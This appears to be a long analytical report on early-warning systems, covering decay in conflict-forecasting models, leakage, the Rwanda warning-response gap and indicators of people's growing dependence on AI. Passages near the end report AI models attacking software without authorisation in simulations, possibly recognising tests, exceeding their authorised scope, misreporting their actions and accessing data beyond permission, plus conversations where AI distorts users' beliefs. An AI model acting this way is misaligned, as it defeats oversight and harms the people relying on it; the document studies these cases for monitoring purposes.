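*The Future Is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020) re-ran the Task Force's model on newer data. Between 1995 and 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had tested it on, 85.7% of onsets of instability were in countries the model ranked in the top fifth for risk. Between 2005 and 2014, only 35.3% were. A randomly chosen fifth of countries would include about 20% of onsets, so the model went from more than four times as good as chance to less than twice as good. If onsets were as common as before, the share of its warnings that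 were followed by an onset fell from 7% to about 3%.

The model missed the crises in Egypt, Libya and Syria during the Arab uprisings. It rates autocracies as much safer than partial democracies with factionalism, so it was unlikely to predict them. Leaving out the uprisings did not restore the model's accuracy, so they don't fully explain the decline. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with about 20 onsets in each decade, it would produce a fall this large well under 1% of the time.

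Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model of nonviolent uprisings and in a 2013 model of the onset and continuation of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and others. They attribute these problems to changes in the drivers of instability over time. They also warn against treating a successful forecast as proof of the theory behind it, since a theory that seemed right in 2004 could have looked wrong ten years later.

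The Task Force model's accuracy varied over the whole period and peaked in 1995–2004, so "decay" may not be quite the right word. The original test fell in the model's best years, and the published figure overstates its accuracy in other decades. Builders of a new warning system should therefore test it on several separate periods and report the worst result along with the best.

### A forecast published in advance

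Publishing a forecast and waiting to see what happens is a stricter test than the back-test Goldstone and colleagues ran. The Atrocity Forecasting Project did this in August 2012 with a list of the 15 countries most at risk of a new genocide or politicide (the mass killing of political opponents) between 2011 and 2015. It ranked 142 countries on 19 indicators, using data up to 2010. In *Genocide Forecasting*, Goldsmith and Butcher later scored the list against three records of what happened.

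| Record of outcomes | Hit rate | Share of other countries correctly left off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force | 50% | 90% |
| Genocide Watch, a campaign group | 44% | 92% |
| Warnings by United Nations advisers | 33% | 92% |

Fifteen countries picked at random would have included about 11% of the events, so the list was three to five times as good as chance. Its precision depends heavily on which record is right. Genocide Watch counted nine onsets, four of them in countries on the list, so 4 of the 15 warnings (27%) were correct. The Task Force's percentages fit just one hit out of two onsets, which would mean only 1 warning in 15 was correct. The third record is less useful as a test because it shows where the United Nations was worried rather than where mass killing began.

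The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.96, even though the forecasts missed half or more of the events. This is possible because an event in a country ranked 20th out of 142 raises the AUC but still counts as a miss if the list stops at 15.

Goldsmith and Butcher's best evidence that the method improves on expert judgement is a single case. Data from 2010 and earlier put the Central African Republic at the top of the list, while the International Crisis Group began to signal serious concern only after a coup there in 2013. Goldsmith and Butcher present this as an anecdote, and one correct forecast cannot show how often a statistical list would beat expert judgement.

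V-Dem's watchlist and near misses included most of the countries that Nord and colleagues newly classed as being in democratic decline a year later. But every country in those groups had already undergone at least half the decline that the definition requires. The groups can show that a decline is continuing, but they are little help in predicting where the next one will start.

### The two VIEWS competitions

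The VIEWS forecasting team has twice invited other researchers to compete on the same task, with entries scored against what later happened. Entrants in the first competition used data up to August 2020 to predict how the monthly number of conflict deaths would change between October 2020 and March 2021. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month.

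Accounts of one prediction competition's results seem to conflict because they compare the entries with different forecasts and use different scores. *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reports that the entries could predict changes better than a baseline model. But most of them lost to a forecast that the number of deaths would never change. For October 2020, every country-level entry beat the organisers' benchmark model. On a score that adds a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong, a forecast of no change beat all of them.

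A forecast of no change is hard to beat because most countries have no conflict deaths in most months. A model that predicts a small increase in every country will be slightly wrong about all the peaceful ones, and these errors can outweigh a correct warning about one war. Vesco and colleagues also found that combining all the entries gave better forecasts than the average entry, though slightly worse ones than the best entry.

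The second competition ran from July 2024 to June 2025 and drew 24 entries from 13 teams. This time, entrants gave a probability for each possible number of deaths. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, compares all of these probabilities with the actual number of deaths. Lower scores are better, and if the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error.

Hegre and colleagues applied this score to three simple forecasts for earlier years, each made with data up to the previous October. One always predicted zero deaths, so its score equals the average number of deaths per country per month. Another assumed every month would resemble the last month on record. The third, called Conflictology, treated each country's previous 12 monthly death tolls as equally likely outcomes.

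| Year | Always zero | Same as the last month | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |

In 2019, forecasts based on a country's recent past had 60% less error than predicting zero deaths everywhere. In 2022, when the war in Ukraine escalated, they did worse than predicting zero. The worst score came in 2023, when the "same as the last month" forecast used the death toll from October 2022 for all twelve months. The war in Tigray was at its deadliest around that October and ended in November.

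In February 2025, with four months of the competition left, PRIO listed Conflictology in first place for both countries and small areas. Conflictology was the organisers' own benchmark rather than an entry. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that performed best over the full year for areas about 55 km across, but ranking first among the entries does not by itself mean it beat Conflictology.

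### When the drivers change

A forecasting model relies on past relationships between indicators and outcomes. It can fail later because new kinds of cases appear, such as social media campaigns that bring crowds onto the streets in a week, or because a familiar indicator no longer means the same thing. For example, infant mortality may stop distinguishing weak states from strong ones once cheap vaccines reduce it everywhere.

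Re-estimating the model as new data arrive restores accuracy only slowly when events are rare. The Task Force's model was estimated from 117 onsets, and about two more occur each year. After five years, the new onsets would make up only 10 of 127, or 8%. Even if the drivers had changed completely at the start of those five years, the estimates would hardly change.

Discarding old data solves that problem but leaves too few cases to learn from. Mittermaier and colleagues also had to decide how far back to look when choosing, for each region, between a model trained on that region and one trained on the whole map. Choosing based on the previous one or two years of performance gave worse forecasts than using three years, and using five brought no meaningful improvement. They attributed this to how much performance varied from year to year.

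Their results also show that how far a model has decayed can depend on the score. In 2018–2020, their model's errors on the main score were 10% to 12% lower than those of a forecast of zero deaths everywhere. In 2021–2023, they were only 1% to 4% lower. But a few enormous battles dominate this score, because it follows the number of deaths almost perfectly. Another score measures how much probability the forecast gave to the correct range of deaths, such as zero, one to two, or more than 1,000. On that score, the model's advantage over predicting zero stayed between 26% and 31% in all six years. The model remained about as good at distinguishing dangerous places from safe ones, but neither it nor any simple benchmark predicted how many people would die.

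Frequent updating plausibly prevents decay, though the two tests differ in too many other ways to prove it. The Task Force's model relied on slow political and social conditions, whereas Mittermaier and colleagues used data on recent violence, which follows a war wherever it moves. Relying on recent violence also has a drawback, because a model can track violence without foreseeing it.

### Persistence that passes for foresight

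Places that had violence last month usually have it this month too. A model that has learned only this can get excellent scores and appear to anticipate wars. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports how the accuracy of VIEWS forecasts changed as its builders added groups of indicators. The table includes average precision, which averages a model's precision as the alarm threshold falls and is higher when the model raises fewer false alarms.

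| VIEWS model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Baseline and conflict history | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Baseline, conflict history and geography | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| All groups of indicators | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Best combination of models | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Conflict history accounts for about four-fifths of the total improvement on either measure. A separate model in *The Currents of Conflict*, which used only the pattern of past violence in time and space, came within 0.02 of the best AUC. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes another model of this kind. Without political or economic indicators, it had higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence tested.

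A map of forecast deaths can look like a blurred map of past deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the VIEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023 with the previous year's deaths. The forecast put high numbers in the same four squares as the year before and medium numbers around them. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. Such a map could still help a relief agency decide where to keep supplies, because most of next month's violence will probably be near last month's.

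Mueller and Rauh found that conflict history barely helps to predict outbreaks in countries long at peace, so it is much less useful for prevention. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high overall score whether a system would detect a new danger. They can find out by reporting accuracy on hard cases separately and comparing every model with a simple forecast of no change.

Forecasts about AI could easily create the same illusion of accuracy. At the insurer whose clerks gradually stopped opening claim files, the share of claims they examined fell from 96% to 75% in five quarterly steps. A forecast that always repeated the previous quarter's share would have been wrong by only 4.2 percentage points on average, but it would have missed the decline at every step. A forecast that extended the latest change would have done better here, but it could not have predicted the decline before it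 began.

### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a model's training data include information that was not available at the time of the forecast. Filling in missing data is a common cause. Suppose a country's economic growth for 1990 is missing, and software estimates it from similar country-years in the whole dataset, using whether a war followed as one of the variables. The estimate will contain a trace of the outcome. A flexible model can learn to recognise such traces and will seem to predict wars that its data already revealed.

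This has happened in research on civil war, where several papers claimed that complex methods such as random forests made far better predictions than logistic regression, the simple method the Task Force used. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) re-examined these papers and found that every such claim failed because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantially better. The errors were in the data and code, so reading the papers would not have revealed them. The 2022 paper also identified 17 fields in which leakage had affected published results.

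Complex methods can still help. Mittermaier and colleagues also tried a form of logistic regression for predicting whether an area would have any deaths, and it did two to three times worse than their methods based on decision trees. Their data were monthly and covered 13,110 small areas, so there were more patterns to find. They also guarded against leakage. To forecast December 2018, they used data up to October 2017, a gap of 14 months. The model had to learn from examples with the same gap, and the last one started in August 2016 because any later example would have required knowing about deaths after October 2017.

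Mild leakage may also have inflated the measured accuracy of the Task Force's model. For their 1995–2004 test, Goldstone and colleagues re-estimated the model using only earlier data, but they had chosen its four indicators after studying crises up to 2003. An analyst in 1994 might have chosen different ones. Some of the fall from 85.7% to 35.3% could therefore reflect an inflated first result rather than a change in the world. It is hard to say how much, but similar problems in two other models suggest that leakage isn't the whole explanation.

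Leakage is much harder to avoid with language models because the text they learn from may include reports of the events they are supposed to predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on conflicts in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East from 2020 to 2024. The models worked either from what they had learned in training or with news summaries and statistics from the previous three months. Both models came out in 2023, so for much of the test period a model's correct answer could come from its training data.

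*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses more recent events, from late 2023 to early 2026. The model receives 60 days of evidence about a conflict and predicts whether deaths in the next 14 days will exceed 130% of the previous two-week level. If the previous level was 20 deaths, escalation means at least 27. The main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and 21% of them escalated. Always answering "no" would therefore be right 79% of the time, so any claimed accuracy should be compared with that figure. All five countries were already at war, so the test measures whether a model can predict that a war will get worse. The researchers also ran the unchanged system on 300 cases from 12 other countries, including Poland, which is a fairer test of whether it works elsewhere.

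Dividing the cases by date keeps later events out of the data researchers train on, but a language model may already have read about those events. The safest test uses only events after the model's training data end, which leaves very little to score for hard cases. Suppose a model has been available for six months and 100 countries have been at peace for years. At Mueller and Rauh's rates of 0.2% to 0.5% a month, between one and three outbreaks would occur in that time. The supplier could easily replace the model before anyone knew whether it predicted outbreaks well.

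### Biased and interrupted data

Most databases of conflict deaths depend on news reports. According to research summarised by Mittermaier and colleagues, the details of recorded events seem reasonably accurate, but it is often hard to tell how much violence goes unreported. Coverage depends on what editors find newsworthy and on whether information can reach reporters. If an army cuts off a district's telephone network, the district might look more peaceful in the data just as the killing gets worse.

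Researchers can't easily find this error by scoring their forecasts, because they use the same databases to train a model and to check it. If nobody reports deaths in a remote district, a model that predicts none there will score perfectly. Bias can also make violence appear to change when it hasn't. For example, recorded violence may rise when a news agency opens a local office, even though actual violence has not.

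Late data can delay the scoring of forecasts. Until mid-2017, the Task Force's record of genocides stopped at 2014, so nobody could use it to score all of the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list. A discontinued series, such as the Polity scores behind the Task Force model's strongest indicator, needs a substitute, and even a good one will classify some countries differently. A threshold chosen for the old scores may then produce too many or too few alarms, even if nothing has changed in the countries themselves.

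AI records could have all of these faults. An insurer's software supplier may change what counts as "opening" a file, or a manager may stop collecting a figure that has become embarrassing. Analysts can correct for the first problem fairly easily by recording the old and new measures side by side for a few months and adjusting the threshold. An insurer that stops reporting needs separate treatment, because dropping it from the data could make the industry look safer than it is.

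### The greatest danger for an AI warning system

For AI, changing drivers are probably the worst of these problems, because no test on past data can show that an indicator will keep its meaning after the next AI system arrives. Researchers can avoid leakage by keeping later information out of their tests, and they can expose persistence by comparing a model with a forecast of no change. Biased records are more serious than either, because the organisations being watched would produce many of them, but auditors can check a sample.

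Suppose an alarm sounds when clerks open fewer files. It catches 80% of the insurers that later cannot work without AI and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 2% of insurers are heading for that outcome, only 14% of the flagged insurers are among them. Then the supplier adds a good summary to each claim, so that clerks can judge many claims without opening the file. If the alarm now flags half of the safe insurers, the share of correct flags falls to 3%. The alarm can also miss real cases. A new system might open every file automatically, and the alarm would stay silent while the clerks forgot how to do their jobs.

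Either change could happen in one software update, whereas the decline in the Task Force model's accuracy took a decade to appear. This speed matters because a fall in accuracy takes time to detect. In a hypothetical example, 600 insurers work without AI for one week each year and 12 fail. An alarm that used to precede 80% of failures now precedes only 40%. If analysts treated six or fewer hits out of 12 as a sign of trouble, they would notice the fall 84% of the time and wrongly suspect one only 2% of the time. But this check needs a full year of results. With a new AI system every six months, the 12 failures would come from at least two different systems. One quarter's results would contain only about three failures, too few to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from chance.

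Some relationships may be more durable. People tend to lose skills they don't practise, whichever AI system does the work instead. Direct tests of those skills should also stay valid, since testing whether an insurer's staff can handle a week of claims without AI measures the same ability in 2030 as in 2026, even if all the software has changed. These tests are too expensive to run every week, so insurers will still need cheaper indicators between them.

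It would therefore be sensible for analysts to stop relying on a cheap indicator's old threshold whenever a supplier substantially changes its system, until they have compared the indicator with a new round of direct tests. Insurers with the same supplier could share that round. If 50 of them each planted 20 wrong recommendations among their clerks' claims, they would have 1,000 results within a few weeks, without waiting for an insurer to fail.

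## From warning to response

Mueller and Rauh estimate what prevention could save by assuming that a government intervenes whenever a country's risk passes the threshold, but governments seldom do. They remark that peacekeeping is geared to countries with recent violence, where conflict is easy to predict, although keeping a peaceful country out of conflict would bring huge benefits. Researchers call the failure to respond adequately to a sound warning the warning–response gap.

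A warning may not lead to a response because whoever has the information doesn't pass it on, or because whoever receives it doesn't believe it, has no agreed action to take, or decides that the drawbacks of acting are too great. All four failures occurred in Rwanda within a year.

### Rwanda, 1994

In August 1993, Rwanda's government signed a peace agreement with a rebel army drawn mainly from the Tutsi minority. That month Bacre Waly Ndiaye, a United Nations (UN) human-rights investigator, published a report on massacres of Tutsi civilians and raised the question of genocide. Soon afterwards, Canadian general Roméo Dallaire led a UN team to Rwanda to work out how many peacekeepers the country needed. An independent inquiry for the UN, chaired by former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, concluded in 1999 that the team had not known of Ndiaye's report.

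On 11 January 1994 Dallaire, now commanding the peacekeepers, sent a cable to UN headquarters in New York. An informant who trained a militia linked to the ruling party said he had been ordered to register every Tutsi in Kigali, the capital. He suspected his superiors were planning to exterminate them, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. Dallaire intended to seize a cache of at least 135 weapons within 36 hours.

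Headquarters refused, saying a raid went beyond his mandate. It told him to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia, and to the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. Carlsson's inquiry criticised officials for not also informing the Security Council. After the UN confronted the ruling party, the party's leader reportedly ordered the militia's weapons to be handed out faster.

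Doubt played some part in the refusal. Dallaire could not rule out a trap, and many officials who took the danger seriously expected a return to civil war rather than genocide. But the risk to peacekeepers probably mattered more. Three months earlier, Somali militiamen had killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, and Iqbal Riza, who signed the reply to Dallaire, later said that officials had wanted to avoid another Somalia. In February, Belgium's foreign minister asked for a stronger mandate, but the inquiry found no sign that anyone had seriously considered the request.

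On 6 April, unidentified attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and the killing began that night. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day and Belgium withdrew its troops, much as the informant had described. On 21 April, the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. By then there was little doubt that massacres were happening. Samantha Power recounts in *Bystanders to Genocide* (2001) that a US Defense Department paper still advised caution about the word "genocide", because using it might oblige the government to act. In May the Council voted for 5,500 troops, but few arrived before the genocide ended in July. At least half a million people had died, and the inquiry put the number at about 800,000.

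Researchers disagree about how much a faster response would have achieved. Alan Kuperman estimated in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001) that a large American force sent once the genocide was evident could have saved only about 125,000 people, because the killers worked faster than aircraft could deliver troops. If he is right, the best time to act was January, when the evidence was much weaker.

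Macedonia is a partial success. As Yugoslavia broke apart, President Kiro Gligorov asked the UN for peacekeepers before any fighting had reached his country, and the Security Council agreed in December 1992. About 1,000 soldiers watched the borders until 1999, when China vetoed a renewal shortly after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. Macedonia had no war in those years, though an insurgency broke out in 2001. The deployment was small, and the government receiving the warning wanted to act on it, but nobody can show that war would have come without the soldiers.

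### Can better procedures close the gap?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. In the best-known cases, he wrote, the crucial mistakes usually came from the leaders who received the analysis and less often from the analysts. Evidence of a coming attack is nearly always ambiguous, and leaders interpret it according to what they already believe.

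Betts added that every remedy creates a new problem. More sensitive alarms produce more false ones. An official devil's advocate, appointed to challenge the prevailing view, soon becomes easy to ignore because everyone knows that objecting is the job. Reforms adopted after a disaster also weaken, because the burden of maintaining them continues while memory of the disaster fades. He recommended modest improvements and a "tolerance for disaster", meaning policies that can survive a surprise.

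Betts's argument is convincing about ambiguous evidence, but it explains only part of what happened in Rwanda. By late April the evidence was clear, and governments still did not act. His argument establishes that some warnings will always fail, but because he drew mainly on famous failures, it cannot show how often ordinary procedures work.

Research on the gap between warning and response has concentrated on the people who receive warnings. Alexander George and Jane Holl, in *The Warning–Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), point out that leaders may resist a warning because accepting it would force them to make a hard decision. Analysts can make that decision easier by presenting options along with the danger. Sweijs and Teer go further by advising people to agree on criteria and a list of interventions beforehand, so that they can argue about them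 when nobody is under pressure.

Humanitarian agencies have tried agreeing on the response to a flood warning before it comes. In 2020 the UN set a flood forecast level for Bangladesh that would automatically release money, and decided who would spend it and on what. When the forecast crossed that level in July, the World Food Programme sent cash to more than 20,000 households before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found that households that received the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating.

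Floods are an easy case, since nobody profits from one and the cash does little harm if the river stays low. Dallaire had no such low-risk option. A list agreed in October 1993 could have required that credible evidence of a militia registering civilians by ethnic group go to the Security Council within a day, and that the force then search for weapons. Governments afraid of another Somalia might have refused to sign it, but Dallaire would at least have known whether they would support him before he needed them.

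### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments, rebels and companies also react to forecasts, unlike rivers. Successful prevention makes a correct warning look like a false alarm, which can distort later forecasts.

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 countries a 20% risk of conflict, and the response prevents half of the outbreaks. Ten countries have a conflict instead of 20, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. A model retrained on these results would give such countries a 10% risk. If the alarm threshold were 15%, it would issue no warnings the following year, nobody would respond, and 20 conflicts would break out.

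Evaluators can correct for the effect of the response if they know what share of outbreaks it prevents. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% risk of conflict, but conflict breaks out in only 10% of cases after a response. If the response prevents half of outbreaks, the risk without it was 10%/0.5, or 20%, and the forecast was right. If it prevents only a quarter, the risk was 10%/0.75, or about 13%, and the forecast was too high. Evaluators cannot tell from the outcomes alone which explanation is correct.

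Researchers can test whether responding to warnings prevents outbreaks by comparing countries just above the alarm threshold with countries just below it. Their risks are nearly the same, so a difference in outbreaks should come mostly from the response. Because outbreaks are rare, this requires a lot of data. If the risk at the threshold is 5% and the response prevents a quarter of outbreaks, researchers would need roughly 4,200 cases on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

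Organisations are easier to study than countries, because there are more of them and experimenting on them is less objectionable. If a regulator could afford to help only half of the insurers flagged as losing the ability to work without AI, it could choose them by lottery and help the rest a year later. Comparing the two halves would show whether the help worked, and tracking the insurers still waiting would show whether the warnings were right. Forecasters can also test a new model privately for a year before anyone acts on its warnings.

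Fear can make a forecast come true, as when people who read that their country is heading for civil war buy weapons, which may frighten their neighbours into doing the same. With AI, a confident prediction that insurers will soon have no claims clerks could discourage people from training as clerks, and insurers would then have to automate. Forecasters can limit this by sending warnings confidentially, but recipients can more easily ignore a warning that nobody else has seen.

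Those being monitored may also improve the indicator without reducing the risk. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars emitted far more on the road, and researchers uncovered the cheating by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

AI systems may be able to recognise a test. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorisation. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation but attacked anyway, so it was not hiding bad behaviour in those cases. Another model that noticed the test might behave well only until it was over. The remedy, as with cars, is to test without notice and in conditions as close as possible to ordinary use.

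### Who would receive a warning about AI

UN headquarters sent Dallaire's information to the president whose party ran the militia. Warnings about gradual disempowerment would also tend to go to organisations with a reason to disregard them, though usually an innocent one. An insurer whose clerks are losing their skills has been saving money by delegating their work to AI. Its AI supplier earns more as the insurer's dependence grows. A regulator does not profit this way, but its government may want the tax revenue or fear falling behind other countries. The clerks, by contrast, have a motive to exaggerate the danger because they would gain from less delegation.

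Two decisions by AI companies in late 2026 show how receivers with such mixed interests act. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the model as more persistent in completing tasks, so these failings may have come with a useful trait.

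Here OpenAI acted on a warning despite the commercial loss. Jackson notes that it lost a product just before its annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, its main rival. OpenAI had been slower to warn others, apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. It also planned to build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the successor, seven weeks after shelving Astra. That could be enough time to correct the faults, but it also meant that customers did not wait long for a new model.

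Anthropic's decision had a different origin. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The stated purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that neither a safety or security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay.

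Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, and safety was the reason Anthropic gave for waiting.

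Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to a permanent rule of this kind. They found that it would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. Researchers would lose little while they waited, because the previous model is only slightly worse. In these forecasting models, a short wait for every new system achieves more than one long pause.

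Early-warning systems are meant to prompt action before an incident. But because no incident prompted the delay, outsiders cannot tell what would prompt another. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic's earlier slowdown was easier to interpret. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the slowdown followed unauthorised actions by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

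Anthropic once committed in advance to stop training any model that reached a certain capability unless the company could be certain of safety. Semafor reported that it later replaced this commitment with more flexible responses, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reliability of an action agreed in advance therefore depends on the party that can cancel it. Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about independent monitors in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comparing them with bank regulators, who are effective because a government can impose serious penalties. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

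Getting rivals to accept such a body may be harder than designing it, as the Internet Governance Project (2026) argues from its own failed efforts to create a neutral organisation for attributing cyberattacks. A more modest arrangement would cover only one country's insurance industry. Insurers could agree with their regulator that any firm whose clerks catch fewer than 70% of planted errors must train more clerks within six months. The regulator and the clerks' union would receive the results on the same day as the managers, and any exemption would be public. Because the rule would bind every insurer, none could gain an advantage by ignoring it.

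Even so, neither company's decision was a response to gradual disempowerment. In its tests, OpenAI caught a model exceeding its instructions and misreporting its actions. A model that did exactly what its users asked would have passed those tests, and the users would have had more reason to hand their work to it.

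## Indicators from records of AI use

AI companies already hold records that can help show how much people delegate to AI and how carefully they check the results. Chat services store conversations. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, also log each time the user approves or refuses a command or interrupts the agent. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, so they describe people who use Claude.

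### Conversations that could mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure disempowerment. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

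Transcripts rarely reveal people's values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have such an effect. They looked for three kinds:

- Reality distortion: the AI confirms questionable beliefs or fails to challenge them. In severe cases it confirms delusions or makes up information.
- Value judgment distortion: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
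- Action distortion: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a partner the messages it writes, word for word.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For action distortion, "mild" means the user asks for input on minor decisions but keeps authority over them, and "severe" means the user hands over many decisions across different areas of life. The software also grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

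Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds each appeared in at least 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development.

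Some users gave signs that the harm had already happened, such as regret at having sent a message the AI wrote. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018% for action distortion. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

The ratings are only roughly accurate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter more when cases are rare. If the software wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the figure for reality distortion. Early warning depends on trends, however, and a constant error would distort those less.

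### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10% throughout.

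They do not attribute the rise to any single cause. High-risk subjects such as relationships became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the increase, yet the rise was spread over several months. Users may also have become more willing to reveal distress.

Different people may also have begun to leave ratings, or people may have left them for different reasons. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 30 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model cuts those complaints to 200, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 4.3%, although there are still only 30 of them.

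User ratings would be a poor early-warning indicator. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell well below average only where users had already acted against their values or judgment, often with signs of regret, so a company that monitored satisfaction would detect the problem only after the harm was done.

The definition also leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars, for example, does not count for someone who has GPS. At the insurer whose clerks stopped opening claim files, the screening stage would probably discard the clerks' exchanges with the AI as technical work, even if the firm could no longer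 operate without the AI. The measure is more relevant to culture and personal life, where people might gradually start expressing an AI system's views as their own.

### Tasks handed over whole

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, comes closer to measuring delegation. Its automation share is the percentage of conversations in which Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. It covers "directive" requests, such as translating a document, and feedback loops, in which the user asks for an edit and then for small adjustments (Anthropic, 2026, June edition). In the remaining conversations, which the Index calls augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together.

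The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* recorded a rise in the share of directive conversations from 27% to 39%. It classed 77% of business use as automated, compared with about 50% of use on the chat service. These businesses had connected their own software to Claude, so there was often no person in the conversation.

The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) added ratings of task complexity and Claude's autonomy. The June edition replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling, but its main text gives no overall automation share and uses the share only to compare groups of users. A warning system would need every edition to report the same measure, calculated the same way.

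The June edition also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in its chat and Cowork products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when producing the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, which suggests that product design affects how much people delegate.

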